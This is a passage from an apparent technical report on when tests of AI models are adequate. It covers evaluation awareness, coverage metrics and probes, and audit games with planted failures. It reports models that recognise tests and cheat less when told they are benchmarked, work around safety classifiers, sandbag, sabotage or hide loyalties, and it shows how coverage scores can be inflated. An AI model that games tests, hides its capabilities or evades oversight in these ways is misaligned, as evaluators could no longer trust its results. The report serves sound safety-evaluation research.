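Only 459 of the 2,880 answers, or 15.9%, were right. Santos-Grueiro takes the drop as further evidence that behaviour in a standard test reveals little about the policy behind it. The drop also suggests that the model had learned particular phrases rather than what a test is, since all but one of its valid labels were "refuse". A tester who varied the wording would soon have noticed a problem.

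The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce a model that responds to a cue. It is weak evidence about whether models develop this behaviour without being trained to, or whether they respond to subtle cues.

Santos-Grueiro accepts that behavioural tests can find violations and put an upper bound on how often a model misbehaves under the tested conditions. He also stresses that good behaviour in a test does not imply deception, but he objects to treating a pass as proof of how the model behaves everywhere.

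### Testing on real traffic

One response is to draw the tests from real use, so that they contain no cues for the model to recognise. Williams and colleagues simulate deployment by having a new model continue real conversations. This is a large improvement on handwritten scenarios because it avoids their invented names and convenient coincidences.

However, a replayed conversation still contains text that another model wrote. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether transcripts of real use came from tests. The answers depended partly on which model had produced the transcript, and transcripts from Claude models generally looked the most like real use. When the judging model rewrote up to the last nine messages, the original model's identity still explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in the answers. Replay therefore leaves traces that a model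 could use to recognise a test, though this result doesn't show that models treat replayed conversations as tests.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) warns that flaws in the simulated computers used in its automated audit can reveal to the model that it is being tested. The audit puts each model through about 4,100 simulated sessions. Only a few are built on real internal sessions, partly because one model's transcripts are unusual input for the next model.

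Monitoring real use avoids the problem of imitating it. When Anthropic monitored use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But monitoring detects a leak only after it has happened. It therefore suits failures that a company can reverse, and it works best with a small group of users at first.

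### How often leading models recognise tests

Li and colleagues also measured recognition directly. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three closed families, the newest model did best. On an earlier benchmark that they cite, models scored up to 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

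Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because the question itself suggests that the models may be in a test. The scores are an upper limit only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Chinese models can also recognise tests. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the US level within a few months. Constantin (2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models that could tell they were being tested, in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

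Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a lower limit on how often it recognises a test. According to Li and colleagues, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs that tested for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they may still recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier using the models' activations could distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

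Anthropic now looks for this unspoken recognition in its audits. *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarises the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports it in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Later system cards use a stricter measure that counts a transcript only if the model's internals link recognition of a test to a concrete choice. cheema (2026) collects these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*: 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

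These percentages are rough because they come from one model's reading of another model's activations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. cheema's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no information about in which direction, or by how much, recognition changes the model's behaviour.

### How much their behaviour changes

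Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and for many models the change looks small. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Knecht and others in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. But comparing runs by whether the model mentions a test can mislead, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

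Deliberately changing the cue gives better evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

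peralice calls the work very tentative, as it took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment. But a second observation points the same way. Over a whole benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Yet Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with a weak grader, and peralice's impression is that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. A buyer who compared them on the traps alone would probably overestimate the difference.

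Researchers can also suppress the internal signals that a model recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that doing this in Mythos Preview increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Marius Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar experiment, in which suppression reduced mentions of testing and increased misaligned behaviour. He considers the result consistent with models behaving better because they recognise a test, but says the causal question is still open. Suppression could also damage something else that limits misaligned behaviour.

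A test may also overstate the risk if a model misbehaves because it thinks its environment is fake. Anthropic reviewed transcripts already flagged as concerning and found cases in which Mythos 5.1's internals suggested that it thought the environment was fake, and it then took an unauthorised action. In other cases, it behaved well without mentioning the test it appeared to have recognised. Misbehaviour in an environment the model thinks is fake still matters, because the model could mistake a real system for a fake one.

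### A proposed axiom: independence from testing

None of Weyuker's axioms excludes a test set made up entirely of tests the model can recognise. To exclude such test sets, this report proposes a further axiom, *independence from testing*, under which a test set is adequate only if it gives evidence that the results do not depend on signs of testing. Those signs should include hints of grading or training, because models don't always distinguish these from signs of testing. For example, OpenAI quotes a model whose reasoning refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment".

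Ordinary software often satisfies the axiom without extra work. The original message program reads only a recipient and an approval status, so a tester can enter exactly what an employee would. For the office agent, the company can run versions of the same tasks that vary in how easily the agent can recognise them as tests. Suppose the agent leaks in 5% of tasks with a goal conflict when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on the leak rate in real use that 300 runs without a leak would support.

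| Version of the task | Recognised as a test | Expected leaks in 300 runs | Limit after 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as a test | 100% | 0 | none |
| Ordinary simulation | 60% | 6 | 2.5% |
| Close copy of a real task | 20% | 12 | 1.25% |

The limits count only runs that the agent does not recognise as tests. Recognised runs contribute nothing, like runs in which the mail tool crashes. If the agent recognises a share a of n runs, the rule of three gives a limit of 3/(n(1 – a)) instead of 3/n. This assumes that the unrecognised runs otherwise resemble real tasks and that the company can measure a. An estimate of a based on what the agent says is likely to be too low, which would make the limit look tighter than it is.

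Comparing versions of the tasks provides a check that doesn't require knowing the value of a. If leaks become more common as the tasks become more realistic, the results depend on signs of testing, even if no version is perfectly convincing. Adding a label is the easiest comparison to make, but it is informative mainly when behaviour changes. If behaviour doesn't change, the agent may be indifferent to tests, or it may have recognised the unlabelled version as a test too.

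Whether the axiom is compatible with monotonicity depends on what "evidence" means. If a criterion requires the versions to produce similar leak rates, a test set with 300 clean runs of each version is adequate, but it could become inadequate if further copies of real tasks produced leaks. The correctness condition creates the same conflict, and the solution is the same. The criterion should require enough runs of each version to reveal a difference of a stated size, whether or not one appears. Extra tests then can't make the set inadequate, and any difference counts against the agent in the verdict. Such a criterion still lacks diminishing returns, because the versions are informative only in combination.

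Applicability is harder to satisfy. If "evidence" meant proof, no behavioural test set would ever be adequate because, by the theorem, an agent could always behave well in every version the company can build and leak only in real use. The axiom therefore has to require evidence only up to a stated limit. Even then, the number of clean runs needed rises steeply as the agent recognises more tests, and no behavioural test set is adequate if it recognises all of them. For an agent that recognises 95% of realistic tests, ruling out a leak rate of 1% takes about 6,000 clean runs, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 600,000.

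The company can discover this early by measuring recognition in a small pilot, which is enough for the weaker form of applicability suggested earlier. It has to repeat the pilot for every new model, since newer models tend to recognise more tests. For the same reason, a fixed benchmark cannot satisfy the axiom for long.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. Under the proposed axiom, this was the right decision, because readers learned more from the refusal than they would have from a clean score.

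The axiom doesn't protect against every way a model can pass tests and fail later. Anthropic describes a strategy that needs no cue, in which a model takes a harmful action so rarely that the action probably won't appear in testing but will appear a few times in large-scale use. Only the number of test runs limits that risk, so a criterion for the office agent needs both a sample size and a check on signs of testing.

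## Criteria that read the model's internals

Behavioural testing takes a lot of work when a model recognises most of the tests. Evaluators with access to the weights and activations can also ask whether the tests exercised the parts of the network where a failure would arise. Branch coverage measures which branches of a program the tests ran. Researchers have looked for an equivalent for neural networks since 2017, at first by counting the neurons that tests activated.

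### Neuron coverage and its refinements

A neuron in a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. ReLU, a very common activation function, outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t on at least one test:

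NC(P, T) = (number of neurons with output above t for some test in T) / (number of neurons in P)

Ordinary code coverage is of little use here because a network runs the same lines of code for almost any input. Neuron coverage varies more. A standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered 57.7% of the neurons in one network and 83.6% in another.

Later measures use finer rules taken from code coverage. Multisection coverage divides the range of outputs that each neuron produces on the training data into equal sections and requires a test in every section. Boundary coverage requires tests that push each neuron outside that range. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) adapted modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Their sign-sign coverage requires two tests for each pair of neurons in adjacent layers. From one test to the other, the neuron in the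 earlier layer must switch on or off while the rest of its layer does not, and the neuron in the next layer must switch too.

Sun and colleagues also ordered the measures by subsumption. Full sign-sign coverage guarantees full neuron coverage, because a neuron that switches between two tests is on in one of them. The strictest measure, comparable to path coverage, requires a test for every pattern of active neurons, and there are far too many patterns to test. Neuron coverage is among the weakest, and a few ordinary inputs can bring it to 100%.

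### Whether higher coverage means more failures found

In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) adapted Zhu and colleagues' definition of an adequacy criterion to neural networks. Their intuition for coverage measures is that high coverage suggests the tests have exercised more of a network's behaviour, so fewer bugs should remain undetected. Most experiments do not support this intuition.

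Neuron coverage can miss large gaps in a test set. In *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) measured it on ten sets of 28,000 images, where each set contained only one digit. Every set scored 73.3% or 73.4%, and all ten together scored 73.5%. By this measure, a test set of only fours is about as adequate as one with every digit.

Studies of failures also suggest that coverage is a poor guide. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images and compared their sign-sign coverage with their share of adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err. The correlation was –0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial inputs. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and *Black-Box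 Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reached similar conclusions about coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests to raise coverage, and these tests detected fewer defects and looked less natural.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the first papers reported success because their methods also searched for adversarial inputs, and that this search found the failures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that a direct search using gradients works better than one driven by coverage. But retraining on the failures found by the gradient search did not fix those found by the coverage search, so the two seem to find partly different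 faults.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, repeated the comparison on language models. They started with 5,000 inputs that a model handled correctly, then added either 5,000 altered copies that it got wrong or 5,000 that it still got right. In one example, misspelling "How" as "Htow" did not affect the answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it. If coverage tracked failures, the failing copies should have raised it much more. Averaged over 33 combinations of measure and model type, they raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the other copies did. In models of the GPT and Llama type, boundary coverage rose by 22.1 points with the failing copies and by 21.6 with the others. Many of these differences were statistically significant, but nearly all of the increase came from the inputs being new. Coverage was more useful as a check on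 variety, since it tracked how evenly a test set represented the classes in 30 of the 33 combinations.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) are more favourable in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. They found significant differences in coverage between normal queries and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. A detector based on activations told the two apart with an average accuracy of 93.61%. This is good evidence that activations contain information about safety, but it does not show that a test set with higher coverage has checked more of the places where a model can fail.

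### A score that falls when tests are added

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, blamed the poor results on treating each neuron as a separate unit. They listed eight requirements for a better measure, such as accounting for correlations between neurons and needing no hand-picked thresholds. Their measure, NLC, meets all eight. It scores a test set by how widely each layer's outputs vary and how strongly they vary together.

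Monotonicity is not among the eight requirements, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) points out that NLC violates it. Suppose a network has one neuron, and two tests give it outputs of 0 and 10, for a variance of 25. A third test with an output of 5 lowers the variance to 16.7. Ren and colleagues found that adding three kinds of failing inputs to a test set for Llama-2 lowered its NLC score from 0.180 to 0.177, 0.169 and 0.162.

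A revised version, NLC+, ignores any test that would lower the score, which makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the outputs arrive as 0, 10, 5, the last test is ignored and the score is 25. If they arrive as 0, 5, 10, each later test raises the variance, so all three count and the score is 16.7. Because the same three tests can get different scores, NLC+ isn't a function of the test set.

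### Two networks that differ only on paper

Neuron coverage has a different defect that does not depend on the tests. The two networks below each have one input x and a single ReLU neuron.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | max(0, 0.1x) | max(0, x) |
| Output of the network | 5 × neuron | 0.5 × neuron |
| Neuron's value when x = 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Network's output when x = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
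| Neuron covered at a threshold of 0.25 | no | yes |

Network B is network A with the neuron's incoming weight multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight divided by 10. If the neuron had a bias, that would also have to be multiplied by 10. The two networks give the same output for every x, because max(0, 10u) = 10 × max(0, u). Yet the test x = 1 gives 100% coverage in B and 0% in A. A developer could rescale every hidden neuron in a large ReLU network this way and raise the network's coverage without running another test.

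Some versions are unaffected by rescaling. Sun and colleagues set the threshold at 0, and rescaling never changes whether a neuron's output is above 0. Multisection and boundary coverage compare each neuron's output with that neuron's own range, and rescaling multiplies both by the same factor. Dividing every output by the largest in its layer helps only if all the neurons in the layer are rescaled together. For example, if two neurons output 0.1 and 1, only the second passes the threshold. Multiplying the first output by 100 makes them 10 and 1, which become 1 and 0.1 after the division, so only the first passes.

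Copying neurons gets around all of these fixes. If a test activates one of a network's four neurons, coverage is 25%. Replacing the active neuron with seven copies, each with a seventh of the original outgoing weight, leaves the network's function unchanged but raises coverage to 70%, because seven of its ten neurons are now active.

Most language models use activation functions other than ReLU, but these models allow similar changes. In an attention head, which combines information from different words, one matrix produces the head's output and a second transforms it. Multiplying the first matrix by any invertible matrix, and the second by the inverse of that matrix, changes the head's output but nothing computed after the second matrix. Ren and colleagues count the numbers in the head's output as neurons.

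Weyuker's renaming axiom rules out this kind of dependence in ordinary programs by requiring that renaming variables not change which tests are adequate. A counterpart for networks is *invariance to rewriting*, which requires that the same test sets be adequate for P and Q if a rewriting on an agreed list turns P into Q without changing any output. The list could include reordering, rescaling or copying neurons, and changing the coordinates between two matrices.

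The axiom has to refer to a list of changes, because a criterion invariant to every output-preserving change would treat all equivalent models alike and so violate antiextensionality. The listed changes preserve the steps of the computation, so they would not turn one of Kumar and colleagues' skull-drawing networks into the other, and a criterion could still distinguish the two. Evaluators can easily check invariance by applying the listed changes to a model and recomputing its score on the same tests.

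### RACC: covering directions instead of neurons

Most of a language model's neurons have nothing to do with safety, so *RACC* ("representation-aware coverage criteria"; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage only along directions that distinguish harmful prompts from one another. These are directions in the hidden state, a long list of numbers that each layer of the model reads and adds to.

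The first step is a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the categories of harm in a benchmark. Wei and colleagues record the hidden states that these prompts produce in layers 15 to 18 of 32. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the hidden states differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ next most, and so on. They keep 64 directions. For a test prompt x with hidden state h(x), the *concept activation* along direction v_j is

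f_j(x) = v_j · (h(x) – μ₀),

where μ₀ is the average hidden state of the calibration set. Some directions have a recognisable subject. The prompts with the highest activations on one of them asked how to make a crossbow or a spear. Wei and colleagues also sort the calibration prompts into 32 clusters, and define six measures:

| Measure | Share of | that some test |
|---|---|---|
| Safety feature | directions | activates above 5.0 |
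| Top-k feature | directions | has among its two strongest |
| Feature intensity | intensity levels, ten for each direction | reaches |
| Semantic cluster | clusters | falls into |
| Pairwise concept | pairs of directions | activates above 2.5 together |
| Cluster boundary | clusters | falls into, but more than 8.0 from the centre |

The design follows three principles. Near-duplicates of existing tests should not raise coverage, harmless prompts should not raise it, and prompts that make the model misbehave should raise it most.

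Wei and colleagues tested this on 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5, using harmful prompts from the SorryBench and ORBench benchmarks. They added equal numbers of different prompts to a plain test set. The table shows the average rise in the six RACC measures and in five neuron-based ones.

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
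|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Rewordings of old ones | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful attacks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

RACC ranks the four kinds as intended on both benchmarks. The neuron-based measures give the highest scores to harmless prompts, since these differ most from the rest of the set. Wei and colleagues also used the measures to pick prompts from a SorryBench pool in which half were rewordings or harmless. Among the first half of the picks, 75% were useful when chosen by the first three RACC measures, compared with 25% when chosen by the neuron-based measures, which did worse than random picking.

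The evidence that RACC rewards successful attacks is weaker. On Vicuna and SorryBench, attacks and new harmful prompts raised the average by the same 7.6%. Wei and colleagues write that attacks raise the first three measures much more than new prompts do, whatever the thresholds, but in their tables for this model and benchmark, new prompts raise those measures at least as much at every setting. They tested only models with 13 billion weights or fewer and leave open whether the results hold for much larger ones.

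### Are the three principles right for adequacy?

The principles describe a good collection of attack prompts, but such a collection may not test a model enough. Ignoring near-duplicates saves effort, but Angell and colleagues found that rewording a question can greatly raise its harm rate. A rewording that exposes a failure may add nothing to a RACC score.

Ignoring harmless prompts makes sense when the claim is that a model refuses harmful requests. It works badly for the office agent, whose leaks can start from ordinary requests, like the one to forward results to "the billing head". RACC doesn't always ignore harmless prompts. In one case study, the prompt that most increased pairwise coverage asked how the model protects user data from hackers.

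The third principle would make adequacy depend on the verdict. If only successful attacks could complete the coverage, nobody could adequately test a model that resists every attack. This is the reverse of Weyuker's correctness condition, under which only a model that passes can be adequately tested. RACC avoids the problem because it uses the hidden state that a prompt produces, not the reply.

### The two measures against the axioms

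| Property | Neuron coverage, threshold above 0 | RACC |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | unknown for most networks | certain only for the semantic cluster measure |
| Monotonicity | holds | holds for a fixed calibration set |
| Antiextensionality | holds for a bad reason | holds for a bad reason |
| Invariance to rewriting | fails | holds for single neurons, fails for the hidden state |

Some neurons may never activate, just as some code may never run. In the study by Byun and Rayadurgam, all 280,000 images together left about a quarter of the neurons uncovered, and so did the training set. Perhaps no image can activate those neurons, or perhaps digits are too much alike, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations. RACC has a more basic gap, because Wei and colleagues use it to rank test sets without specifying what score is enough.

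Both measures are monotonic because a single test is enough to meet each obligation. They also have diminishing returns, unlike sign-sign coverage, which needs two tests to cover anything. If evaluators add a new kind of harm to RACC's calibration set, the directions change and an old test set may score lower. This does not violate monotonicity, because what the tests have to cover has changed.

Neuron coverage is antiextensional because networks A and B are equivalent yet need different tests. But this difference is unrelated to where either network might fail, and neither measure uses evidence about where that might be.

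RACC does better on invariance. It uses the hidden state between layers, so rescaling or copying a neuron inside a layer doesn't affect it. But it still depends on the scale of the hidden state, even though the models in the study normalise that state whenever a layer uses it. If a developer multiplied everything that enters the hidden state by 10, the outputs would stay the same apart from rounding, but every concept activation would be ten times as large and far more would pass the fixed threshold of 5.0. The results suggest that differences in scale between models already affect coverage. Plain test sets covered about half of the directions in Vicuna and Llama-2 but 99% or more in Qwen, which left almost no room for better tests to raise that measure.

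Wei and colleagues offer a version that sets its thresholds from the calibration set. This would solve the problem if they did not then restrict the thresholds to a fixed range. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, because if v is a principal component, so is –v. Replacing v with –v turns an activation of 6 into –6, and the formula as written would then no longer count the direction as covered. Taking the absolute value of the activation would fix this.

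### Harms missing from the calibration set

The most serious objection to RACC is that it is circular. The calibration prompts determine which concepts count toward coverage, so RACC can reveal gaps only in the coverage of harms that someone has already thought of. If a prompt moves the hidden state at right angles to all 64 concept directions, every concept activation is 0, however dangerous the prompt is.

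An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows the effect, although they present it as evidence that RACC measures the right thing. They calibrated RACC on two of ORBench's ten categories, then scored sets of 100 prompts, with each set drawn from two categories. Sets with only one of the calibrated categories scored 10% lower on average than a set with both, and sets with neither scored 25% lower.

This result creates two problems for an adequacy criterion. Tests of a harm missing from the calibration set add less to the score, so a tester who wants a high score has a reason to leave them out. And a test set that contained none of the calibrated harms still got three quarters of the score, so a fairly high score doesn't show that the tests covered those harms. The semantic cluster measure is the extreme case, because the 100 calibration prompts fall into all of the clusters by construction, and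 running them again gives 100%. Wei and colleagues kept calibration and test prompts apart, and any standard based on RACC would need the same rule.

A list of scenario types is also limited to what its writers thought of, but anyone can read the list for the office agent and notice that it lacks a calendar tool. The 64 directions in a hidden state are much harder to inspect. Evaluators could publish the calibration prompts and treat them as part of the specification. They could also leave one category out of the prompts at a time and check whether tests of that category still raise the score. If those tests don't, the measure would probably miss a new kind of harm too. Wei and colleagues accept that their measure inherits any gaps in the benchmarks and suggest extending it to emerging harms and other languages.

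### When has a probe been tested enough?

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt is malicious. The probe is also a program with a specification, so an evaluator can ask whether the probe was tested adequately. The main risk is that it works only on data like its training examples.

The evidence is mixed on whether safety directions generalise to new kinds of test cases without retraining. Wei and colleagues state that they can, and cite six papers, but one of these, a 2025 paper that Wei co-wrote, is subtitled "Why Probing-based Malicious Input Detection Fails to Generalize". Wei and colleagues' own results drop by 25% on other categories, which suggests that the directions partly carry over.

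Clean separation in one dataset can also result from how the dataset was built. Zhou and colleagues found that hidden states in the last layers of Llama-2 formed separate clusters for normal queries, queries the model should refuse, and attacks. But they made every attack in this experiment by adding a suffix from one automated method to a query the model should refuse. The clusters may reflect the suffixes rather than whether the attack succeeded, and a probe trained on them could miss an attack written in plain English.

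Evaluators therefore need to test a probe in each setting where they will rely on it, using examples with the property and examples without it. Suppose the company wants a probe that detects when the office agent is about to send data without permission. If the agent has three tools, and scenarios look either like tests or like real work, there are six settings. To show with 95% confidence that the probe misses fewer than 5% of leaks in each setting, the company needs 59 leaks per setting, or 354 in total, and the probe must detect all of them. If the agent leaks in 1% of runs, collecting that many would take about 35,400 runs. The company will probably have to provoke leaks, and then it needs evidence that real leaks look similar inside the model.

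For some properties, nobody has the right labels. An evaluator knows which prompts came from tests, but not which ones the model recognised as tests. The classifier in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* separated test prompts from other prompts, which shows that the activations contain information about where a prompt came from, but not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

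A probe's test results also apply only to the model it was tested on. Suppose a developer rotates the coordinates of the hidden state and adjusts every layer that reads it to compensate. The outputs stay the same, but the old probe now reads the wrong coordinates, so its earlier tests are no longer evidence that it works. This justifies antiextensionality here, the property that tests adequate for one model can be inadequate for another with the same outputs. Evaluators should therefore retest the probe after any update to the weights, even if the model seems to behave as before.

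### Auditing without a list of parts

Interpretability audits go further than single probes by trying to explain how a model reaches its decisions. A coverage criterion for such an audit needs a list of parts to examine, like the list of branches in branch coverage, but there is no agreed list. Ren and colleagues count neurons, including the outputs of attention heads but not the intermediate numbers used to compute attention. Yuan and colleagues use the layer as the smallest unit. Wei and colleagues use 64 directions, but also tried 16, 32 and 128. Covering 60% of a model's internals would mean something different under each choice.

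One alternative is to list questions instead of parts and derive them from the safety claim. For the office agent, an audit might have to answer three:

| Question | Experiment |
|---|---|
| Does one mechanism check for permission whichever tool the agent uses? | Disable the mechanism and see whether leaks appear with every tool |
| Does recognising a test affect the decision to send? | Suppress the signs of recognition and rerun the task |
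| How does the agent tell that a recipient is an outsider? | Alter the suspected signal and see whether the agent stops asking for approval |

Such a criterion is monotonic, since answered questions stay answered after further experiments. It can require experiments that change the activations, so an audit that only observes them doesn't satisfy it. It is also invariant to rewriting, because the questions don't mention particular neurons. Like any list, it doesn't reveal failures outside its questions, but outsiders can read the questions and propose more.

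Auditors can also measure how much of the behaviour their audit leaves unexplained. They disable everything they have not described and count how often the agent still makes the same decision. The rarer the failure, the larger the share of decisions the described parts must reproduce. If they reproduce 95% of decisions and the agent leaks in 1% of runs, all of the leaks could lie in the unexplained 5%. To rule out a leak rate of 0.01% this way, the described parts would have to reproduce at least 99.99% of decisions, weighted by how often each situation occurs in use.

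Neither option shows that the auditors would recognise a dangerous mechanism if they found one. The most direct evidence comes from audits of models with planted failures, where someone other than the auditors knows what the failures are.

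## Whether the tests and the grader can detect a failure that is there

A clean result is reassuring only if the tests and the grader would have caught a failure. Since the 1970s, software researchers have checked this by planting small faults in programs and rerunning the tests. AI researchers now do something similar with models.

### Mutation adequacy on a five-line program

Mutation adequacy turns planted faults into a criterion. As Weyuker defines it, apart from the correctness condition that she set aside, it works in four steps:

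1. Copy the program many times and make one small change in each copy. Testers call the copies mutants.
2. Discard the equivalent mutants, which give the same output as the original on every input.
3. Run the tests on the original and on each remaining mutant. A test "kills" a mutant if the two outputs differ.
4. Accept the test set if it kills every remaining mutant.

The correct version of the message program is short enough to do this by hand:

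```
1  input recipient, approved
2  send := yes
3  if recipient is outside the company then
4      send := approved
5  output send
```

The table shows the outputs of the program and five mutants on three tests, with differences from the original in bold.

| Version | Approved, to an outsider | Unapproved, to a colleague | Unapproved, to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | no |
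| Line 2: `send := no` | yes | **no** | no |
| Line 3: "inside" for "outside" | yes | **no** | **yes** |
| Line 4: `send := not approved` | **no** | yes | **yes** |
| Line 4: `send := yes` | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Line 4: `send := send and approved` | yes | yes | no |

The first two tests cover both branches but kill only three of the five mutants. The last mutant is equivalent to the original program, because `send` is always yes when line 4 runs. Discarding it raises the score from 60% to 75%, and adding the third test raises it to 100%. Equivalent mutants are harder to identify in larger programs. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, notes that no algorithm can identify all of them, so a tester may not know whether to add another test when a mutant survives.

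The mutant that survives the first two tests, `send := yes`, is the typing error that branch coverage missed earlier. If the programmer had made that error, the correct program would be one of the mutants, and the two would behave differently only on an unapproved message to an outsider. Every mutation-adequate test set would so include such a message, and a grader with the right answer would fail the program on it.

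The criterion doesn't use a grader, because it compares two programs with each other, not with the specification. In the textbook chapter's main example, a program that converts line endings, one test failed to kill a mutant because the mutant and the original made the same mistake. One author had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct. Comparing the program's output on that test with the expected output would have revealed the fault.

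### Two assumptions about faults

Mutation adequacy depends on two assumptions. The competent programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct programs, so a faulty program differs from a correct one by only a small change in its text. The coupling effect hypothesis is that tests that catch small faults also catch large ones, which often amount to several small faults at once. According to *Fault-Based Testing*, the method is guaranteed to find a fault only if both assumptions hold.

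Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, compared mutants with other faults in eight programs. One program, from the European Space Agency, came with 38 real faults. Across 5,000 random sets of 100 tests, the median set caught 75% of the mutants and 76% of the real faults. In the other seven programs, engineers had planted the faults by hand, and the test sets caught on average 22 percentage points fewer of these than of the mutants, probably because the people who prepared the programs had discarded faults that many tests caught. Mutants were therefore a good substitute for real faults and faults chosen by people were not, although only one program had real faults to compare.

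Neither assumption transfers directly to a neural network. Nobody writes its weights by hand, so we have no reason to expect a harmful model to differ from a safe one in only a few weights. Researchers instead plant a failure by training a copy of a model to misbehave in a known way. They call such a copy a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of humans.

### Audits of models with planted failures

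In an audit game, people or AI agents examine these models without knowing what the failure is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four teams found the objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours.

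AuditBench repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run, the agent could name ten possible behaviours, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

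In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, where a model hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. The other three were harmless but could have odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic, but did not train them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only with users who already held extreme views.

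| Audit | What the auditors had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | prompts, transcripts and activations; 160 hours of work | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | permission to train the models; 80 more hours | 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | a person working with an AI agent | 5 of 5 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | chat only | 35.5% of runs succeeded |
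| Sheshadri and colleagues | chat and the best extra tool | 58.0% |
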